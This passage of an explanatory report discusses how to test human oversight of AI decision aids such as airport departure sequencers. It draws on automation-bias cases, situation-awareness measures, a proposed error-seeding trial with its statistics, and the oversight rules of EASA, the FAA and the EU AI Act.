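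The board criticised a largely automatic operating approach suited to heavy missile attacks, which did not come. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new displays, software and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, agreed that crews had trusted the system too readily, but put more emphasis on expertise. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that the Army had relied on routine drills and inexperienced crews because it believed the automation worked. Requiring operators to approve the machine's classifications helps little if they can't judge whether those classifications are correct.

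The lesson about defaults applies directly to airports. Before people work with a departure sequencer, they should know what it will do if they give no instruction, and whether a preparatory step such as marking a flight "ready" will release new times to everyone. The comparison with Patriot is weaker for the decision itself, because a Patriot crew that waits may die if the missile is real, whereas a controller can usually send an aircraft around with little harm.

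### Conditions that recur, and where the comparison fails

| Case | Time | Information besides the machine's answer | Practice | False alarms | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | No fixed deadline | The full image, with marks hidden at first | 11 of 16 radiologists read over 5,000 examinations a year | Common but quick to check | Used often |
| Nuclear action under the NRC's test | More than the slowest crew needs, plus a margin | Plant instruments | Timed simulator runs | Must not obscure the signal to act | Limited when a safety system is working correctly |
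| Tempe car | 5.6 seconds | A view of the road | Mostly watching | Uber delayed braking to avoid them | Complete |
| Tornado shootdown | About a minute | Very little | Drills on general threats | Broad rules made them likely | Formal, but training favoured firing |

These conditions seem to work only together. The Tempe operator had a view of the road and could brake at any moment, but was not looking. The Patriot crew was paying attention but had little information to check the display against. Four cases are too few to tell how much each condition contributes, especially as investigators chose two of them because people had died.

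General training about AI may not give people enough practice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. But it did not replace experience with that system's mistakes, and the Patriot crews also lacked such experience with their own system.

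A low rate of false alarms looks less essential than the other conditions. MASAI's software rated 3,800 examinations as high risk, but radiologists found only 338 cancers in the whole AI group, so at least 91% of those ratings did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. This did little harm because a second look took seconds and the hospital had planned for it. The sepsis program had a similar share of false alerts, but it also missed most of the cases it was meant to find. An airport may therefore be able to tolerate many false warnings about baggage delays if someone has time to check them, but not about runways.

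These cases differ from an airport mainly in that most involve one operator, or one crew, within one chain of command. A Patriot battery answers to its battalion, and a nuclear plant can change its procedures and retrain all its crews. In the late-departure example, the handler, the airline and the tower each control part of the response. Even if the handler refuses the new time, the tower may already have given the runway place to another flight. To measure how long a correction takes, as the NRC does, an airport would need several employers to release staff for the same exercise. However, an airport has more people who might notice an error, as the Delta captain did at Boston, while the Tempe car had only its operator.

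## How human oversight can be tested and what regulators require

An airport that brought handlers, airline staff and controllers together for a timed exercise would need to measure both how quickly they corrected an error and how well they were following the traffic beforehand. A team may recover from one error only because it was easy to see.

### Measuring what people know

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) interrupts a simulation to test awareness. Researchers stop the exercise at a moment the controller cannot predict, blank every screen and ask questions such as:

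- Which aircraft is third in the departure order? (perception)
- Which flight can no longer make its target take-off time? (comprehension)
- Which two aircraft will meet at the next taxiway junction? (projection)

Researchers compare controllers' answers to questions about the traffic with the simulator's record. If controllers got 75% right when they built the departure order by hand and 55% when software built it, they would be following the traffic less closely with the software, even if departures ran equally well.

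SAGAT does not rely on people to rate their own awareness, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it may test memory rather than awareness. A controller who has forgotten a flight's position but knows where to find it on the screen could work well and still score badly. Freezing the simulation to ask questions also disrupts the task, and it can't be done with live traffic.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze by leaving the displays on. An expert asks the controller, for example, whether flight A or flight B will be ready first, and records the answer and the time it takes. EUROCONTROL based its own method, SASHA, on SPAM. However, a question can point controllers to something they had overlooked, and so improve the awareness it is supposed to measure. A slow answer may also mean only that the controller was busy. Researchers can partly allow for this by first asking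 whether the controller is ready for a question and timing that reply separately.

Eye tracking does not require asking people questions, and it is most useful for finding checks they did not make. A controller who never looked at the taxiways display cannot have compared the new order with it. A glance is much weaker evidence that someone did make a check, as shown by the test-track drivers who hit an object while looking straight at it. Asking people to rate their own awareness is easy, but those who have lost track often do not know it, and people remember their good periods more easily than their bad ones.

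*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) recommends evaluating US Army helicopter technology with several complementary measures in realistic scenarios, including unusual and difficult ones. Combining measures can help explain a result. For example, if controllers' SAGAT scores fell but they still looked in the same places, they would probably be looking at the traffic without working out what it would do next.

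Other methods test how information moves between people. Nguyen and colleagues describe one called coordinated awareness of situations by teams (CAST), which tracks how team members interact during a task instead of questioning each person. In the late-departure example, researchers could note when the handler learned that the loader was working again, whom the handler told and when the tower changed its plan.

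### Measuring what people do with advice

Software can easily count how often people override it, but the same count can come from very different operations. Suppose that three airports each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them:

| | Airport A | Airport B | Airport C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones refused | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Right ones refused | 0 | 18 | 0 |
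| Wrong ones accepted | 0 | 18 | 80 |
| Share of right advice accepted | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 0% | 90% | 80% |

All three have an override rate of 2%. Staff at airport A catch every error, while staff at B mostly refuse good advice. Airport C has a much worse tool, and its staff stop only a fifth of its errors. The override rate combines three unknown quantities:

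override rate = error rate × share of wrong advice refused + (1 − error rate) × share of right advice refused

An airport therefore needs the last two rows of the table, which can be calculated only if someone knows which recommendations were wrong. In live operations, people may learn this late or never, so researchers plant known errors in a simulation. They also need a separate figure for problems the tool does not flag. The students in Skitka's study missed 41% of these problems but followed 65% of the wrong instructions, a difference that a combined figure would have hidden.

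### A trial of a departure sequencing tool

Suppose an airport wants to test a tool that proposes the departure order. It recruits 20 teams, each with a tower controller, a handler's coordinator, an airline dispatcher and an airport stand planner. The team members sit in separate rooms with their usual displays and telephones, so each person has the same partial view they would have at work. Actors play the flight crews.

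Half the teams work five two-hour sessions by hand, at 35 departures an hour, and then five with the tool. The other half work in the reverse order, so that practice does not favour either condition. The manual sessions contain the same kinds of false information as the sessions with the tool. For instance, an outdated off-block time appears as a handler's entry in the manual sessions and as the tool's prediction in the others. Without the manual sessions, the airport could not tell whether people missed an error because of the tool or because the error was hard to see.

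In the sessions with the tool, researchers plant one wrong recommendation among the 70, which gives 100 seeded errors across all the teams. Some are visible only from the ramp, some only from the tower, and some to anyone who compares two displays. At least one participant must be able to discover each error, because otherwise the team could not be expected to catch it. The researchers also include correct recommendations that look odd, because otherwise a team that refuses everything unusual would seem excellent. Experienced controllers who are not taking part decide beforehand which recommendations are right.

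An error counts as caught only if somebody corrects it in time. If the coordinator notices that 10:15 is wrong but cannot reach the tower before it gives away the runway place, the error still counts as missed. Recording both whether the coordinator noticed the error and whether it was corrected in time shows whether the airport needs a better display or a better telephone line.

In a final session, the tool fails at peak traffic. The screen goes blank for half the teams and keeps showing old times without warning for the others. The second failure is probably more dangerous because someone first has to notice it. At 35 departures an hour, a team that takes six minutes to notice will have sent out three or four aircraft on an outdated plan. The airport can judge recovery by the slowest team's time plus a margin, as the NRC does for nuclear operators.

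The simulation would take 440 hours and use 1,760 hours of participants' time, plus the time of the actors and researchers. That is a lot of time for one tool, but much of the scenario work would carry over to the next version.

### What no missed errors in 100 would prove

If the teams catch all 100 seeded errors and the cases are independent, the miss rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation used for SMART's 180 reroutes (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). A shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit after *n* cases without a miss as roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so getting below 1% would take about 300 such cases. A single miss in 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

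The cases are not fully independent, because each team contributes five and some teams are better than others. If results within a team had a correlation of 0.2, the 100 cases would carry about as much information as

100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 56

independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 5%. The limit also applies only to errors like the seeded ones. If the researchers have not thought of diverted traffic or a failed sensor, catching every other kind of error says little about those.

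People also behave differently when they expect errors. Volunteers know someone is studying them, and after two or three planted errors they can guess that another is coming. They will probably check more than they would after six months at work without seeing an error. Some may take less care because nobody can get hurt, but the usual danger is that the trial makes oversight look better than it is.

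One wrong recommendation in 70 is far more than a good tool should produce. Making the errors rarer would help, but at one in 1,000, collecting 100 errors would take 100,000 recommendations, or nearly 2,900 hours of simulation instead of 200. A quicker approach is to tell participants that they are helping to test a new way of working, get their consent to withhold some details, and explain everything afterwards. Researchers can also analyse separately the first seeded error each team meets. If none of 20 teams misses its first error, however, the result shows only that the miss rate for first errors is below about 14%.

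### Silent running beside live traffic

Next, the tool receives live data for several months while only the researchers see its proposals. Staff continue to run departures as before. This stage measures how often the tool is wrong under real conditions, including weather and faults that were not in the simulator, but it does not measure oversight because staff do not see the proposals.

Researchers can check predicted off-block times against the actual times. If a tool suggests a departure order that nobody used, they cannot observe how it would have turned out. A panel can instead judge the suggested and actual orders without knowing which came from the tool, although its members may disagree.

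The two stages together give an estimate of how many errors would get through. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 silent recommendations are wrong, and that the simulation put the miss rate below 3%:

0.002 × 0.03 = 0.00006

At 500 recommendations a day, up to about one error a month would go unnoticed. If staff missed 30% of errors once they were used to the tool, that would rise to about nine a month. The airport would therefore need to repeat some of the simulator sessions after a year of normal use to check whether the first result still held.

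### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much of the deciding and acting it leaves to people. Its paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026) describes four levels, from 0 to 3. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) sets out the subdivisions of levels 1 to 3. The airport examples below are illustrations.

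| Level | What the AI does | Possible airport example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user | Software sorts camera footage for later statistics |
| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive or analyse | The handler sees a predicted off-block time |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | The controller sees a proposed departure order |
| 2A | Cooperates by acting towards a person's goal under oversight | Software sends out new start-up times, which the controller can reverse |
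| 2B | Collaborates on a shared goal | Software and controller divide the departures and change the division as traffic builds |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Software runs quiet night traffic while a controller responds to alerts |
| 3B | Decides and acts without the possibility of an override | Software keeps aircraft apart after losing contact with the controller |

Level 1B includes both a tool that recommends one departure order and a tool that criticises the order the controller has chosen. The experiments with flight plans suggest that an early recommendation can change how people assess a situation, so a regulator who knows only a system's level cannot tell how likely people are to over-rely on it.

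EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, which covers levels 1 and 2, in March 2024. Its human factors objectives fall into five groups:

- explanations for the people who use the system
- teaming between people and AI
- the means of interaction and style of interface
- the management of errors
- the management of failures

The trial's final session would provide evidence on the last of these. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show that EASA was moving over-reliance from its ethics objectives to human factors, while de-skilling remained on the ethics list. The move makes sense because designers can test for over-reliance and change the system to reduce it.

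Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released in June, is still a proposal, with comments due by 12 August. It adds level 3 and more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning. An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the proposal also introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the person watching. Such a system would not get bored, but it could miss the same errors as the AI if it used the same data, so it would also need to be tested with seeded errors.

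The concept papers help companies prepare for approval but are not binding. EASA published its first formal rulemaking proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 summary of its work lists the first proposal but not the second. The second matters more to airports because EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking include the regulations on aerodromes, air traffic management and ground handling.

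### American guidance and Kirwan's requirements

The FAA released its own AI roadmap, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, in July 2024. The Air Current describes it as a 31-page "living document" with seven principles that favour introducing AI step by step and treating it as a tool, not a human. The roadmap is mainly about how to show that a system is safe when it has learned its behaviour from data. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from AI that goes on learning in use. A trial of learned AI remains valid until engineers change the model, but AI that goes on learning may differ from the system staff practised with months earlier.

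The FAA's roadmap says that the designer "must delineate the responsibilities that are assigned to human beings", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. This prevents everyone from assuming that someone else is checking. But a designer could write "the controller verifies the sequence" without finding out whether a controller has time to do it.

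*Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), written for the FAA, gives more specific advice. Philip Smith also worked on the experiment in which pilots chose the poor route to San Antonio, and Nadine Sarter has studied how pilots lose track of cockpit automation. The guidance concentrates on the design of decision aids for air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance, including tools that raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans. SMART is that kind of tool. The intended readers include programme managers and buyers as well as designers and human factors specialists. Including buyers is sensible because they can make a trial with users a condition of the contract, while a specialist who arrives after the purchase can often only suggest changes to the screen.

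*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) sets out 165 requirements drawn up for the European HAIKU project, in eight areas ranging from human-centred design to organisational readiness. The set is broader than a regulator's because it also covers staff competence, well-being and working practices, which can affect whether people detect an AI's errors. A tower with an excellent display could still fail such requirements if it had too few staff.

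Kirwan wanted requirements that a project could verify with evidence of how the system performs. He applied them to three prototypes, two for cockpits and one for a remote tower. The tower assistant can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale. The design teams found the requirements acceptable and useful at different stages of development. This is encouraging, but the prototypes were at an early stage, and the designers' approval does not show that controllers catch more errors. A team also cannot give 165 requirements equal attention, so it would have to decide which ones must be met before launch.

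### How far Article 14 reaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

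Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight, does not apply directly to most aviation safety systems. Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. As adopted in 2024, Article 108 covered the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft, but not those on aerodromes. EASA says its 2025 proposal supports AI in the areas that Article 108 covers and prepares for its use in others. The requirement for human oversight would therefore apply to a departure sequencer through aviation rules, and only if the sequencer counted as a safety component. A tool that only saves fuel might not count as one.

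Some other airport systems come under Article 14 directly. An AI system that evaluates ground staff or helps with border control could be high-risk because it is used in employment or migration, regardless of the aviation rules. An airport might therefore be directly required by law to provide for human oversight of software that rates baggage handlers before it is required to do so for software that sequences departures.

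The dates changed in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the high-risk obligations, which include Articles 14 and 26:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, biometrics and migration
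- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules

Article 14's requirements for a departure sequencer have to wait for the aviation rules, and neither date by itself imposes them. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the main aviation regulation, so an airport's lawyers should not rely on the 2024 wording of Article 108.

### Which requirements ask for evidence

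Most of these documents fall somewhere between requiring evidence that people perform well and only specifying who is responsible.

| Document | Status | What it asks for concerning people |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with delayed application | A design that allows effective oversight, but no required catch rate |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Law, with delayed application | A competent person with authority |
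| EASA's concept papers | Guidance | A workable human role, but no general pass mark |
| FAA's roadmap | Plan | A clear division of responsibilities |
| Smith and colleagues | Guidance | Decision aids designed around their users |
| Kirwan | Research | Requirements that a project can verify with evidence of performance |

Article 26 and the FAA's roadmap mainly assign responsibility. Article 14 goes further because the word "effectively" could require providers to show that oversight works. A provider might still try to comply with just an override button and a page of warnings about automation bias, but Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions despite a warning.

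EASA comes closer to asking for evidence. In its 2026 paper, it says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An airport could answer by reporting how often its staff accept wrong advice and how long its slowest team takes to recover, but unless the authority insisted on more, it could also answer with a procedure and a training certificate. Those documents are less likely to be enough under the NRC's guidance, because nuclear crews have to perform the task under timed conditions.

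The quality of this evidence can also affect how closely regulators examine the software. EASA proposes that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on an output without this check, the organisation should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. The exemption is reasonable when the check is real, but a supplier might try to avoid scrutiny of the tool by claiming that a controller who presses "accept" is the independent check. If the trial found that controllers accepted 40% of the tool's wrong recommendations, the authority would have good grounds to reject that claim.
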